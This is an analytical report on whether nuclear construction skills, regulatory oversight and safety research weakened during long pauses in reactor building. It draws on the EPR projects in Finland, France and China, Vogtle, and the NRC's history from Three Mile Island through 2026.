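A Finnish project in the 2000s tested how much skill at building reactors European companies still had. In December 2003 the utility TVO chose a new French-German design, the EPR, for its site at Olkiluoto. Areva of France and Siemens of Germany offered to build it in 48 months for €3 billion. Workers poured the first concrete in 2005, and the plant entered regular service in April 2023, more than seventeen years later. It cost about three times the original budget, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Weld repairs at Flamanville 3*.

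The trouble at Finland's Olkiluoto site began when workers altered the concrete mix while pouring the base slab. The utility, TVO, told the Finnish regulator, STUK, only months later, according to *Managing Safety In Subcontractor Networks*. Four of the five forgings for the pressuriser, which controls the pressure of the cooling water, had to be cast again because a propeller in the factory's cooling pond had not been running and the metal hadn't cooled properly. TVO, Areva and STUK had all inspected the factory without noticing, Nuclear Engineering International reported. STUK later found a welder on the site who had no welding instructions to hand, according to World Nuclear News' *Olkiluoto pipe welding 'deficient', says regulator*.

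STUK attributed at least part of the delay to a shortage of skilled people. So many experienced manufacturers had left the nuclear business that project managers had to use subcontractors who needed training in nuclear work.

State-owned EDF began building its own EPR at Flamanville in Normandy in December 2007, planning to spend €3.3 billion and finish in 54 months. In 2019, with the reactor still years from completion, EDF's chairman asked Jean-Martin Folz, a former head of the carmaker PSA, to work out what had gone wrong. *La construction de l'EPR de Flamanville* (Folz, 2019) drew on EDF's internal documents and about seventy interviews. Folz called the project a failure for EDF and devoted a chapter to a "generalised" loss of skills.

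EDF had started its previous French reactor in 1991, sixteen years earlier. Specialists had retired in the meantime, and those who stayed had not used some of their skills. EDF's engineering offices wrote specifications that no contractor could meet, including one for the flatness of the base slab. A Framatome factory at Chalon-Saint-Marcel, which made major reactor components, had had too little work for a long time, and Folz blamed this for a series of serious manufacturing faults. In 2010, for example, Areva found defects in 80% of the welds that attached fittings to the lid of the reactor vessel, and the repairs lasted until 2015.

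Folz identified welding as the worst weakness. Some firms lacked the skill, and there weren't enough qualified welders. There were faults in ordinary structural work as well as in specialised nuclear welds. Inspectors approved the welds on the brackets that support the reactor building's overhead crane, but those welds turned out to be full of defects. A new company had to make another set of brackets, which delayed the work by more than a year.

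The welds that delayed the reactor most were on the main steam pipes. In its safety case, EDF treated a break in these pipes as practically impossible, so the welds had to be of exceptional quality. Welders worked on them between 2013 and 2016, but EDF did not announce until 2017 that the welds fell short of this standard. About fifty needed repair, and eight more were hard to reach because they were where the pipes pass through the containment building. EDF proposed leaving those eight alone, or at least postponing the work until after the reactor had started, but the French nuclear regulator, ASN, refused.

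Folz found that inspection bodies had lost skills too, and that their staff were so busy with paperwork that they paid too little attention to what welders were doing. ASN reached a similar view, attributing the faults in Flamanville's equipment mainly to lost experience and a lack of professional rigour. These findings are the strongest evidence so far that a contraction can weaken safety expertise as well as raise costs. But people did eventually find the faults, and much of the delay came from fixing them before the reactor started. Under a more lenient regulator, the plant would have been finished sooner but been less safe.

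### Lost skill or a bad plan?

Lost skills are a convenient explanation for a nuclear company because they put part of the blame on whoever stopped ordering reactors and suggest that the remedy is to order more. Folz recommended a stable, long-term programme of new plants, and EDF's chairman told French senators that the industry had to "regularly exercise" its abilities. ASN had no such interest in new orders, so its agreement is stronger evidence. Even so, the evidence for other causes is strong.

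EDF's schedule was unrealistic from the start. The table compares the time from first concrete to fuel loading for EDF's last series of reactors (Chooz B1 to Civaux 2) and for the first four EPRs. Most of the figures come from Folz.

| Reactor | Country | First concrete | Months to fuel loading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooz B1 | France | 1984 | 142 |
| Civaux 2 | France | 1991 | 98 |
| Olkiluoto 3 | Finland | 2005 | 185 |
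| Flamanville 3 | France | 2007 | 197 |
| Taishan 1 | China | 2009 | 102 |
| Taishan 2 | China | 2010 | 108 |

EDF took 142 months to get Chooz B1, the first reactor of its previous series, to fuel loading, even with a workforce that had been building reactors for years. Flamanville took 55 months longer, so lost skills do not explain most of the gap between its planned and actual schedules. The comparison with Chooz is generous to Flamanville, because EDF had surplus power at the time and little reason to hurry. Paluel 1, the first reactor of an earlier series, was in service 100 months after its first concrete. But Flamanville's EPR design was also harder to build, with 1.8 times as much concrete as the previous series and four independent sets of safety systems instead of two.

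Some of that complexity came from the response to Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. After those accidents, the designers set out to cut the chance of a major accident to a tenth of its previous level and to keep molten fuel inside the building if the core melted. French and German design teams were evidently still able to work on safety in the 1990s, but their design was very difficult to build.

EDF also started construction when the detailed design had barely begun. Its managers believed that 40% of the design work would be complete when they poured the first concrete, with 3 million hours to go, but the total eventually passed 20 million hours. Engineers made about 4,500 changes, and contractors had to redo finished work. World Nuclear News' *French auditor calls for financing guarantee for future EPR projects* reports the state auditors' view that rivalry between Areva and EDF led to a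 hasty start at both Olkiluoto and Flamanville. The two companies competed for export orders while working together on the design. At Flamanville, EDF learned little from Olkiluoto, where construction had started more than two years earlier.

EDF's contracts added to the problems. It often agreed fixed prices with suppliers based on quantities that turned out to be far too low (one contract ended up with 140% more piping), then renegotiated some contracts as many as ten times. Some suppliers were also unwilling to recruit or invest to meet EDF's deadlines because they saw no further orders coming. A single new reactor may therefore do little to rebuild an industry's lost skills.

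By 2015 the expected cost of EDF's contracts had risen by about €5.5 billion. EDF attributed 35% of the increase to additional materials and work, 12% to regulation, 15% to delay, and 38% to mishaps and the problems of building the first of a kind. Folz thought these categories imprecise and sometimes arbitrary. Poor workmanship would fall mainly under the last two categories, which total 53%, but so would many problems unrelated to skill.

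Bad planning and lost skill are also hard to separate, because planning a large project is a skill. EDF had no full-time manager for Flamanville until 2015. A company that had recently built a reactor might not have started building before the design was finished, though experienced companies make that mistake too.

China's two EPRs at Taishan help to show how much construction experience matters. Folz noted that China had been building reactors steadily for about twenty years and had plenty of qualified welders. Taishan had other advantages too, including lessons from the European sites, a roomier site and two identical reactors built side by side. Nuclear Engineering International reported that the projects started on time and on budget. By Folz's figures, the reactors went 60% over budget and took 110 and 113 months to enter service, about twice the planned 52 but only a little over half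 the time Flamanville took. Taishan 1 then ran poorly for three years, possibly because of a flaw in the design of the reactor vessel, according to *La filière EPR* (2025), a report by the French state auditors, the Cour des comptes.

Flamanville finally loaded its fuel in May 2024. The auditors put its construction cost at €13.2 billion in 2015 prices, three to four times the original estimate after adjusting for inflation. With interest and other costs, the total was €23.7 billion in 2023 prices.

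The gap in French reactor construction was mostly due to EDF's excess generating capacity in the late 1980s and 1990s and, from 1997, a government reluctant to build reactors, rather than to an accident. Finland's long pause followed Chernobyl, but the companies that struggled at Olkiluoto were mainly French and German, so the Finnish pause alone can't explain the skills they had lost.

### Georgia and South Korea

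American companies had a similar experience at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, where construction of two Westinghouse AP1000 reactors began in 2013. The owners expected the reactors to start in 2016 and 2017 and cost about $14 billion. The reactors entered service in July 2023 and April 2024, and the total cost passed $30 billion. Westinghouse went bankrupt during construction, and the owners of two identical reactors in South Carolina abandoned them after spending about $9 billion.

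Some of Vogtle's problems look like the result of lost skill. A new factory in Louisiana delivered large prefabricated sections late and with quality faults, and in 2021 NRC inspectors found problems with how workers had installed electrical cables that the safety systems relied on. But Westinghouse, like EDF, had started with an incomplete design. China's first four AP1000s also took about nine years each, several years longer than planned, although the Chinese industry had never stopped building. A new design can evidently add years to a project even when the industry has recent experience, and America's long gap in construction more plausibly explains the extra delay at Vogtle.

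South Korea never had such a gap. It built reactors steadily from the 1970s onwards, changing the designs gradually, and by the 2000s a typical reactor took about five years to build. When Korean companies moved to a larger design, the first, Shin Kori 3, took about eight. That is much better than the French or American record, which supports the view that steady work preserves design know-how.

But part of the delay at Shin Kori 3 came from a safety scandal. In 2012 and 2013 investigators discovered that suppliers had forged quality certificates for thousands of reactor parts, and the builders had to replace control cables that had failed a safety test. Korea's system for checking suppliers failed even though its builders had all the practice that Flamanville's lacked, which shows that a country can keep the ability to build reactors quickly without maintaining good oversight.

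### The workforce in the 2020s

American universities are again training fewer nuclear engineers, although this time the industry is trying to grow. Bachelor's degrees stayed above 600 a year for most of the 2010s, then fell from 622 in 2019 to 454 in 2022, the latest year in ORISE's survey. About 1,470 third- and fourth-year students were enrolled in 2022, fewer than in any year since 2014 but roughly three times as many as in 2000. Doctorates reached 208, the most since the survey began in 1966, so the supply of future researchers looks healthier than the supply of engineers for plants and factories.

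Forecasts of demand are much higher. The American Nuclear Society, in *WSJ highlights current workforce challenges; signs are hopeful* (2024), cites an estimate that the US nuclear workforce must grow from 68,000 to more than 200,000 by 2050. Vinoski and Hiatt, in *The Nuclear Workforce* (2026), expect nuclear power to need between 9,200 and 10,400 engineers of all kinds by 2030, up from about 7,000 in 2025, if the Trump administration's expansion plans go ahead. Employers would have to find at least 360 more engineers each year, in addition to replacing those who retire. Many nuclear engineering graduates go on to further study, the armed forces or government laboratories, so employers will probably have to retrain engineers from other fields again.

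The largest increase is in the skilled trades. Vinoski and Hiatt expect demand for welders, electricians, pipefitters and similar workers to roughly double by 2030, to between 16,000 and 21,500. Flamanville was short of these workers, and university enrolment figures don't include them. In 2022, the French government announced plans for at least six new reactors. The auditors expect the French industry, which has about 200,000 jobs, to need 100,000 recruits by 2033.

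Young people have some reason to be cautious about forecasts of demand for nuclear workers. In 2008, the American Physical Society warned that the United States might need to double its nuclear workforce. Companies had by then announced plans to apply for licences for about thirty new American plants, but only two of those reactors, both at Vogtle, were completed.

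## Did oversight of the reactors still running get weaker?

The NRC was hiring while American universities were closing nuclear engineering departments. The number of running reactors kept rising through the 1980s even without new orders, and all of them needed inspecting. Safety expertise seems for the most part to have grown among the people who inspected and ran these plants, which suggests that it doesn't always decline when orders stop.

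### Inspectors at every plant

In the mid-1970s, NRC inspectors worked from five regional offices and spent only about a quarter of their time at the plants. By 1978 the agency had 20 resident inspectors, who worked full time at a single site. After the accident it planned to have 174 by the end of fiscal year 1981, according to *Placing Resident Inspectors at Nuclear Powerplant Sites* (1979), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders* confirms that every operating plant had at least one resident inspector by 1981.

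Congress gave the NRC $326.6 million for fiscal 1979. In its *Budget Estimates Fiscal Year 1981* (1980), the NRC asked for $468.5 million and attributed most of the increase to the accident. It planned to raise spending on inspection and enforcement by 57% in two years. Congress gave it slightly less than it asked for. The table shows NRC figures for the years that followed.

| Fiscal year | Budget ($ million) | Budget in 1980 dollars ($ million) | Staff ceiling |
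|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 400 | 400 | 3,066 |
| 1981 | 441 | 403 | 3,300 |
| 1982 | 466 | 401 | 3,325 |
| 1983 | 465 | 385 | 3,303 |
| 1984 | 466 | 370 | 3,416 |
| 1985 | 444 | 341 | 3,491 |
| 1986 | 400 | 299 | 3,491 |
| 1987 | 401 | 290 | 3,369 |
| 1988 | 393 | 273 | 3,250 |
| 1989 | 420 | 276 | 3,180 |
| 1990 | 439 | 281 | 3,195 |
| 1991 | 465 | 287 | 3,240 |
| 1992 | 513 | 308 | 3,335 |

Staff numbers stayed above their 1980 level throughout, although no utility ordered a reactor in those years. The budget fell by 32% after inflation between 1981 and 1988, and research bore much of the cut. The drop in funding therefore does not mean that oversight collapsed, but it did damage research in a way that staff numbers do not show.

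The NRC had about 43 staff for every operable reactor in 1982 and 29 in 1990. Many of the 1982 staff were reviewing plants that hadn't opened yet, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that oversight of running reactors weakened. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) describes how the agency gradually moved its attention from licensing new plants to watching the ones in operation. The NRC still had 181 resident inspectors in 1992.

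When the NRC reported on the resident inspector programme in March 1980, Congress worried that one person might not know enough about every part of a nuclear plant, and that inspectors who saw the same staff every day might stop being objective. According to *N+1 Resident Inspector Staffing Policy* (Travers, 1999), the NRC responded by setting qualification requirements, limiting how long an inspector could stay at a site, and putting at least two at each site. Specialists from the regional offices still handled subjects such as fire protection and engineering design.

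GAO's *Better Inspection Management Would Improve Oversight of Operating Nuclear Plants* (1985) reports that most of the inspectors and utility officials surveyed thought inspection had improved since the accident. But about 40% of inspectors said they didn't have enough time to make sure that plants followed the rules, and many said they had missed mandatory training. The NRC had added inspectors but had also given them more to inspect, and average inspection time per plant fell in 1983.

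### What operators had to learn

Before Three Mile Island, regulators had worried mostly about a large pipe breaking rather than a stuck valve and confused operators. Similar malfunctions had already happened at other plants, but nobody had passed on the lessons. The NRC therefore set up an office to collect and study reports from operating plants, and wrote stricter rules for training, testing and licensing operators. It also had utilities review their control rooms for badly placed or misleading instruments that could hide the reactor's condition.

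Utilities also rewrote their emergency procedures so that operators could respond to symptoms, such as falling water level or rising pressure, before they knew the cause. Previously, operators had to work out which accident they were facing before they could look up what to do. Operators practised on simulators that copied the controls of a real plant, which gave them the regular rehearsal that emergency skills need. The crews of the 1980s could practise accidents that their predecessors had hardly thought about.

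### The spread of probabilistic risk assessment

Another skill that grew during the years without orders was probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how likely accidents are by combining the failure rates of parts and people. Suppose a reactor loses its normal supply of cooling water once every two years. Two backup pumps each fail to start one time in a hundred, and if both fail, the operators fail to find another source of water one time in ten. If the failures are independent, the yearly chance of an accident is

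$$0.5 \times 0.01 \times 0.01 \times 0.1 = 0.000005$$

or once in 200,000 years. But suppose the cables for both pumps run through the same room, and a fault there disables both pumps one time in a thousand. The accident then becomes about ten times as likely. This is not a far-fetched worry. In 1975 a technician at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks, set fire to cable insulation, and nearly disabled one reactor's safety equipment.

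The first large study of this kind, led by Norman Rasmussen of MIT, appeared the same year. It concluded that the risk from nuclear power was very small compared with risks such as fires and dam failures. Critics said that it had left out many possible paths to an accident, and in January 1979 the NRC withdrew its full endorsement of the study's summary. The Three Mile Island accident happened two months later. The study had treated small leaks and human error as important sources of risk, so the accident made its method look considerably better than its main conclusion.

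Risk assessment spread slowly. In the 1980s the NRC's estimates of the chance of a core melting could be ten times too high or too low, and auditors supported its decision to use them only to supplement other evidence. In 1988 the NRC asked the owner of every operating plant to look for weaknesses specific to that plant, and utilities did this mainly through risk assessments. In 1995 it adopted a policy of using risk assessment broadly, because methods and data had improved, partly through research that began after the accident. By then hundreds of engineers had learned to do risk assessments, which few people in the industry could do in 1975.

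The industry had commercial reasons to support the policy. A 1994 consultants' report for the industry called the NRC's approach a "serious threat" to nuclear power, and utilities hoped risk assessment would show which rules were unnecessary. The NRC didn't give the industry everything it wanted. In 1997 it insisted on a spray system inside the containment building of a new Westinghouse design, although risk assessments indicated that the plant was safe enough without one.

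### The industry inspects itself

Utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979. They had learned from Three Mile Island that an accident at one company's plant could ruin business for all of them, so each had a reason to care how well the others ran their reactors. Joseph Rees titled his 1994 book on the institute *Hostages of Each Other* for this reason.

Roughly every two years, INPO sends a team to each plant for about two weeks. The team includes people who do the same jobs at other companies, so a maintenance manager from one utility may watch how another maintains its pumps. The team assesses how well people do their work, not just whether they follow the rules. INPO then rates the plant from 1 (excellent) to 5 and reports to the chief executive. It also holds a private meeting to tell the heads of all the member companies how their plants compare,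 which puts pressure on them to avoid a low ranking.

Besides embarrassing managers, a poor INPO rating can raise a utility's insurance premiums. Nuclear utilities buy much of their property insurance from a company they own jointly, which requires INPO membership and considers the ratings when it sets premiums. INPO can't close a plant, but it can appeal to people who can dismiss the managers. The NRC shut the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania in 1987 after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then wrote a damning letter about the company's management, and its top two executives soon left.

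INPO keeps its plant reports confidential so that workers will speak freely to its inspectors, but this makes it hard for outsiders to check whether a rating is right. Even the NRC made little use of the reports at first. The 1985 audit criticised the NRC for planning inspections without INPO's evaluations, which meant the two groups of inspectors learned less from each other than they could have.

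### Did the plants get safer?

From 1985 the NRC tracked several measures of how well plants were running. The table gives yearly averages per reactor, from Travers. A scram is a rapid reactor shutdown. A safety-system failure is a fault that would have stopped a safety system from working, whether or not it was needed at the time.

| Measure | 1985 | 1987 | 1990 | 1993 | 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
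| Automatic scrams | 5.28 | 3.60 | 1.63 | 1.13 | 0.49 |
| Significant events | 2.38 | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| Safety-system failures | n/a | 3.31 | 3.71 | 3.30 | 2.52 |
| Workers' total radiation dose (person-rem) | 577 | 410 | 336 | 243 | 133 |
| Forced outage rate (%) | 11.0 | 9.5 | 7.2 | 8.6 | 9.7 |
| Time available to run (%) | n/a | 68.0 | 71.7 | 75.0 | 80.5 |

Automatic scrams at an average reactor fell from more than five a year to about one every two years. Significant events, those the NRC considered most serious, fell from more than two a year to one every 25 years. NRC reviews in the 2000s found no statistically significant worsening across the industry.

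Some of the improvement would probably have happened anyway. New reactors tend to have more emergency shutdowns, or scrams, while their crews find the faults. Dozens had opened in the 1980s, so the average should have improved as they settled down. But this doesn't easily explain why the improvement lasted so long. Scrams more than halved again between 1993 and 1998, when hardly any reactors were new.

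Safety-system failures are more worrying. They didn't fall between 1987 and 1993, then dropped to 2.05 in 1994 and rose to 2.98 in 1996. These faults can go unnoticed until someone looks for them, so a high count may partly reflect better inspection. But a plant can run for years without a scram while its backup equipment is broken, so the 91% fall in scrams doesn't mean that the chance of a meltdown fell nearly as much.

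Economic pressure didn't obviously undo the gains. From the late 1990s, utilities sold about half of American reactors to companies that sold electricity at market prices instead of prices set by regulators. Critics feared the new owners would cut spending on safety. Catherine Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared changes at these reactors with changes at those that stayed with regulated utilities. She found safety did not deteriorate after the sales and some measures improved, while the reactors produced more electricity. Her measures, which included unplanned shutdowns and workers' radiation exposure, are of little use for judging the risk of very rare accidents, but they are decent evidence that owners with a stronger interest in profit did not let everyday operating skill decline.

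### A hole in the lid at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a hole about the size of an American football in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Boric acid from the cooling water had leaked through a cracked nozzle and eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only a stainless-steel lining, less than half an inch thick, held back water at about 150 times atmospheric pressure. If the lining had burst, cooling water would have poured out of the reactor, and the plant would have depended on its emergency systems to prevent a meltdown.

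The corrosion had gone on for years, although the plant had resident inspectors and the NRC considered it a good performer. INPO's visitors had missed the corrosion too. Engineers already knew that boric acid corrodes steel and that nozzles like these could crack, but neither the owner, FirstEnergy, nor the NRC followed up the signs properly. The NRC had set up an office to study operating experience because warning signs had not been followed up properly before Three Mile Island either. It closed that office in 1999 and divided the work among others.

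Lack of knowledge was only part of the problem. In late 2001 NRC staff drafted an order requiring the plant to shut down for inspection by the end of the year. FirstEnergy wanted to wait for its planned refuelling, and the NRC agreed to a shutdown in mid-February. The NRC's inspector general later found that concern about the company's costs had influenced the decision. Staff had also justified the delay with a risk estimate that auditors criticised in 2004.

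In 1988 the NRC decided to station one more resident inspector at each site than the site had reactors. By 1999 its managers proposed dropping the extra inspector at sites with several reactors, because the industry's performance had improved. They also planned to cut regional inspection and related work from 425 staff-years in 1998 to 386 in 2001, partly because some plants had closed. Davis-Besse had only one reactor and would have kept two inspectors under the proposal, so this change didn't cause the failure there. But the proposal shows how oversight can shrink after a long period without accidents, even when the number of plants hardly changes.

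### Why running plants kept paying

Unlike a half-built reactor, a finished one earns money. In 1990 the average American reactor produced about 5.2 billion kilowatt-hours. At the average cost that the NRC gives for plants owned by large private utilities, that much electricity cost about $118 million in fuel, wages and maintenance, or about $298 million with interest and other capital expenses included. The owner had to pay most of the difference even if the reactor stood idle. Owners therefore had a strong reason to do whatever kept a reactor running, including required safety work.

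Better operation also largely paid for itself. The average reactor was available for 46 more days in 1998 than in 1987. Preventing a pump failure avoids both a possible accident and a day without sales, so the same maintenance engineers served both safety and sales. These goals conflict when finding a fault means stopping the plant, as at Davis-Besse.

Plants came to pay for the NRC too. In fiscal 1981 the agency expected $13 million from fees, less than 3% of its budget, so taxpayers financed almost all of the expansion after Three Mile Island. In 1990 Congress ordered it to recover nearly its whole budget from the companies it licensed. The fee for each power reactor was about $3 million the following year, under 3% of the reactor's running costs. The fees protected oversight from the lack of new orders, but Congress could still cut the total budget. According to the NRC's *Project Aim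 2020*, the agency's 1998 budget was the lowest in its history after adjusting for inflation.

### Losing staff when work is growing

The NRC's staff later grew from 3,061 in fiscal 2005 to about 3,930 in 2011, amid hopes of a nuclear revival. Most of the expected reactors were never built, and some old ones closed, so the agency had good reason to shrink. In May 2026 it had 37.7% fewer employees than in 2012, according to USAFacts. That would leave about 2,500 people, if its 2012 headcount roughly matched the 3,976 positions in that year's budget.

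But the latest staff losses came as the NRC expected a large increase in applications for advanced reactors. GAO's *Nuclear Power*, published in September 2026, found that the agency had a net loss of about 500 staff between July 2024 and June 2026, mostly through voluntary retirement. That is roughly one in six, based on the figures above. The share of experience lost may be larger, because the most experienced people are the ones who retire. If experience were spread evenly from 0 to 30 years, the most senior sixth of staff would hold about 31% of the workforce's total years of experience.

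Officials and most of the outside experts and industry figures GAO interviewed said that staff departures and competition from industry had become a bigger problem in recent years. A growing nuclear industry can therefore draw engineers away from its regulator by offering them better jobs. Policy may also have contributed, since an executive order in May 2025 required the NRC to reorganise, cut staff, and decide on new reactors within 18 months. It is unclear how many retirees would have stayed without that pressure.

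Congress had tried to help with a law of July 2024 that let the NRC hire people directly, pay them more flexibly and award bonuses. In the next two years the agency gave 18 employees bonuses totalling $335,000 and used neither of the other powers. Officials said this was because the agency was reorganising and had not finished assessing which skills it needed. They had postponed the planning tool for that assessment several times and now expected to complete it by the end of 2026.

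Software may make up for some of the missing people. An NRC official told a reporter that AI was already taking months off licensing reviews (Graham, 2026, *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says*). Faster reviews would help with the backlog, but they are only as safe as longer ones if someone at the agency can still spot errors in the analysis.

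## What happened to nuclear safety research?

Safety research lost a much larger share of its funding in the 1980s than inspection did. A reactor can't legally run without licensed operators, and its owner can't refuse inspections, but it can run for years without anyone studying new ways it might fail. Research therefore has little protection when money or interest runs out. Its history after Three Mile Island is the best available test of whether an accident can weaken the work meant to prevent the next one.

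### Breaking a reactor on purpose

In the 1970s, the accident that most worried regulators was a large cooling pipe breaking. Computer models predicted how fast the water would escape and how hot the fuel would get before the emergency pumps refilled the reactor, but nobody could check the predictions by breaking a pipe at a power station. The US government therefore built a small working reactor, the Loss-of-Fluid Test facility (LOFT), at a laboratory in Idaho to test them.

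For a test, the operators ran the reactor at power and then opened fast-acting valves to imitate a snapped pipe. The pressure collapsed, much of the water flashed into steam, and the emergency system pumped in cold water while instruments in the core recorded the temperature. In the first such test with the reactor at power, in December 1978, the fuel's metal casing reached about 520°C. The regulatory limit was 1,204°C, and the fuel cooled sooner than the models had predicted, so the existing rules seemed to leave a good margin.

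These facilities have to be large because steam and water behave differently in small pipes. A pipe a tenth as wide has ten times as much wall for each litre of water, so the metal heats or cools the water much faster than in a power station. LOFT was far smaller than a commercial reactor, and researchers used rigs of several sizes to learn how results changed with scale.

Safety tests also need permanent teams, because each test takes months to prepare and the people who interpret it have to know which instruments to trust. At Three Mile Island, water escaped through a stuck valve, a much smaller leak than a broken pipe would have caused. The LOFT team switched to testing small leaks and ran its first such test with the reactor at power within eight months of the accident. A new team would have needed years just to build the reactor.

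### A budget that quadrupled, then halved

In 1986 a National Research Council committee published *Revitalizing Nuclear Safety Research*, a study of the American programme. One of its appendices, *Sponsors of Commercial Nuclear Research and Development*, gives the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC's) research funding for three years. The 1987 figure below comes from the NRC's *FY 1987 Budget Testimony* (1986), in which the agency told the Senate that research funding would fall by more than $110 million, about 53%, between 1981 and 1987. The inflation adjustments are approximate.

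| Fiscal year | NRC research funding ($ million) | In 1985 dollars ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 52 | 98 |
| 1981 | 209 | 255 |
| 1986 | 108 | 105 |
| 1987 (planned) | about 98 | 92 |

Funding peaked two years after the accident. Part of the rise was due to LOFT, which was expensive and which the government had committed to building years earlier. But these figures show no sign that Three Mile Island at first made Congress less willing to pay for safety research. Funding fell later, much more steeply than the unadjusted dollar figures show. After inflation, it dropped by nearly two-thirds in six years, to less than in 1975, when far fewer reactors were running.

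Other sponsors didn't fill the gap. The Department of Energy planned to spend $182 million on civilian nuclear research in 1986, but at least 70% of that was for future reactors, and much of the rest was for cleaning up Three Mile Island and LOFT. The utilities' joint research institute spent about $65 million on nuclear power in 1985, but only about a third of it on safety research. After inflation, its nuclear budget had shrunk by about a fifth since 1978.

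The cuts also changed what researchers studied. The NRC cancelled all its research on advanced reactors and reduced its research on waste, earthquakes and the health effects of radiation. But it spent more on studying severe accidents, in which the core melts, and doubled its spending on risk assessment between 1981 and 1986. Three Mile Island was the main reason for this shift. The accident seems to have improved the choice of subjects even as total spending fell.

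### The 1986 study

The committee found that every American facility for large-scale experiments on the current type of commercial reactor was due to close. If another accident raised an unexpected question, no American team could respond as the LOFT team had in 1979.

It also found that, seven years after the operators' errors at Three Mile Island, the budget of the NRC's research office included almost no research on human factors, the study of how people make mistakes and how equipment and training can prevent them. The National Academies' chapter *Eliminating Barriers to an Effective Program of Nuclear Safety Research* took this as a sign that something was "seriously wrong" with how the NRC set priorities. The agency had responded to the accident by tightening its rules on training, but it was no longer trying to learn much more about how such errors happen.

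The committee thought the research staff were losing competence too. Around 1981, the NRC merged its research office with the office that wrote technical standards. People from the standards office gradually took over the management jobs, and fewer and fewer senior staff had ever done research. Weak public support for nuclear power also made careers in the field uncertain, so fewer people were willing to join.

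This last finding is the most direct evidence that a backlash can drain expertise from safety research, but it is limited. The committee gave no figures for how many people public hostility had put off. It also noted that the budget cuts might have made good researchers easier for the NRC to hire, by leaving them looking for work.

### Why research took the cut

In real terms, research accounted for the entire cut in the NRC's budget between 1981 and 1987. The whole budget fell by $40 million before inflation, while research fell by about $110 million, so funding for everything else rose by roughly $70 million, just enough to keep up with inflation. The federal government was trying to reduce its deficit in the mid-1980s, and a law passed in 1985 took a further $18 million from the NRC partway through the following year, but general austerity can't explain why research lost so much.

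The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's planned budget for 1987 was $40.4 million lower than its 1985 budget, and research accounted for $36.5 million of the difference. Spending on inspection and enforcement rose slightly. Most of the cut from 1986 to 1987 fell on contracts with the national laboratories, according to *1987 NRC budget*, a 1986 article in Nuclear News.

The lack of new reactor orders probably mattered less. It left the NRC with fewer licence applications to review and made research on advanced reactors easy to cut. But most of the research concerned reactors like those already running, and the number of running reactors was growing. The NRC told the Senate that new questions were arising as plants aged, about corrosion, metal fatigue and the way radiation makes steel brittle.

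The Idaho laboratory accounted for about three-fifths of the whole cut. Its share of the NRC's research money fell from about 39% in 1981 to less than 18% in 1986, or from roughly $82 million to less than $20 million. Most of that drop came from the decision to end LOFT, which had been the most expensive part of the programme. By then LOFT had served much of its purpose, and the accident had shifted attention from large pipe breaks to other dangers. A research budget can reasonably fall when an expensive experiment ends, but it is harder to defend closing the other large facilities at about the same time and leaving human factors almost unfunded.

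Poor management made research harder to defend. The committee found that the NRC's regulators took little interest in the research programme and often found its results unhelpful. It also found that the memos meant to explain those results went unread or were no use. An NRC document shows that the White House budget office had asked what research contributed to safety when it reviewed the agency's 1982 budget. The committee said it didn't know how much the country should spend on safety research, but it was sure that more money alone wouldn't fix the programme.

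Lost public support is the weakest of these explanations for the budget cuts. Frightened voters have no obvious reason to want less safety research, and funding continued while the accident was recent. Chernobyl can't have caused the cuts, because it happened two months after the NRC presented its 1987 budget to the Senate. Public hostility may have hurt recruitment, but the cuts seem more likely to have happened because the research programme had finished its biggest project, couldn't explain what it did, and faced a government trying to save money.

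The NRC warned the Senate that without the missing research it would have to be more cautious, which could force plants to shut down or run at lower power. An agency asking for money has an incentive to make such predictions, and this one doesn't seem to have come true on a large scale. The average reactor was available to run for more of the year in the 1990s than in 1987.

### Who pays for questions nobody has asked yet?

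Research funding kept falling through the 1990s. In April 1998, *Core Research Capabilities* (Callan, 1998) gave the commissioners the staff's assessment of which research skills the agency needed to keep. Less than two months later, the agency was facing a Senate proposal for major cuts to its whole budget, according to *Statement by the Chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Jackson, 1998).

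In 2000 the NRC brought together 17 people from industry, universities, government and campaign groups to review its research. *Role and Direction of Nuclear Regulatory Research*, which the NRC published in September 2001, reports the panel's views. Members generally agreed that funding was "dangerously low" and that further cuts would put the research office's future in doubt. They thought retirements, departures and budget cuts had steadily reduced the office's technical expertise in some areas. They also said that many test facilities were ageing or closing early to save money.

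Panel members who estimated the shortfall put it at between $4 million and $12 million a year. The estimate is rough because the panel didn't try to reach a consensus and not everyone offered a number. According to the NRC's *Briefing on Office of Nuclear Regulatory Research (RES) Programs and Performance* (2001), members looked at how the research office ranked its projects and which ones it couldn't afford, so the estimate partly reflects the office's own wishes. Even the highest figure is about a ninth of the amount cut between 1981 and 1987, before allowing for inflation, so the panel evidently didn't think the NRC needed to rebuild the programme of 1981.

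It was more worried about which research had survived. Between 80% and 90% of the budget went to questions the NRC's other offices needed answered for their current work. The remaining 10% to 20% was for problems that might arise later, and most members thought this was too little. A regulator can say exactly what research it needs for an urgent decision, but nobody can point to a decision that depends on studying undiscovered faults.

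The NRC's reliance on fees from plant owners made this worse. The fees helped protect inspection, but they also gave owners a reason to oppose research that might never benefit their own plants. The panel's chairman, Kenneth Rogers, a former NRC commissioner, wrote of "continuing successful pressure by licensees" to cut the research budget. Several members wanted taxpayers to pay for research into future problems. The panel included utility executives, whose companies would have saved money, but the change would also have made the research less dependent on companies that its findings might inconvenience.

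The NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety was more positive about the work itself, telling the commissioners at the same briefing that the research on cooling and fuel was strong. It also thought the agency had struck the right balance in its research on how metal cracks in reactor water. Ten months later, workers found the hole at Davis-Besse, which had started with a cracked nozzle. The NRC had kept good researchers in the relevant field, but that didn't ensure anyone would act on what they knew.

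Human factors research was still weak in 2001. The committee expected human error to become one of the most important issues in reactor safety and wanted the NRC to decide what its research on the subject should achieve.

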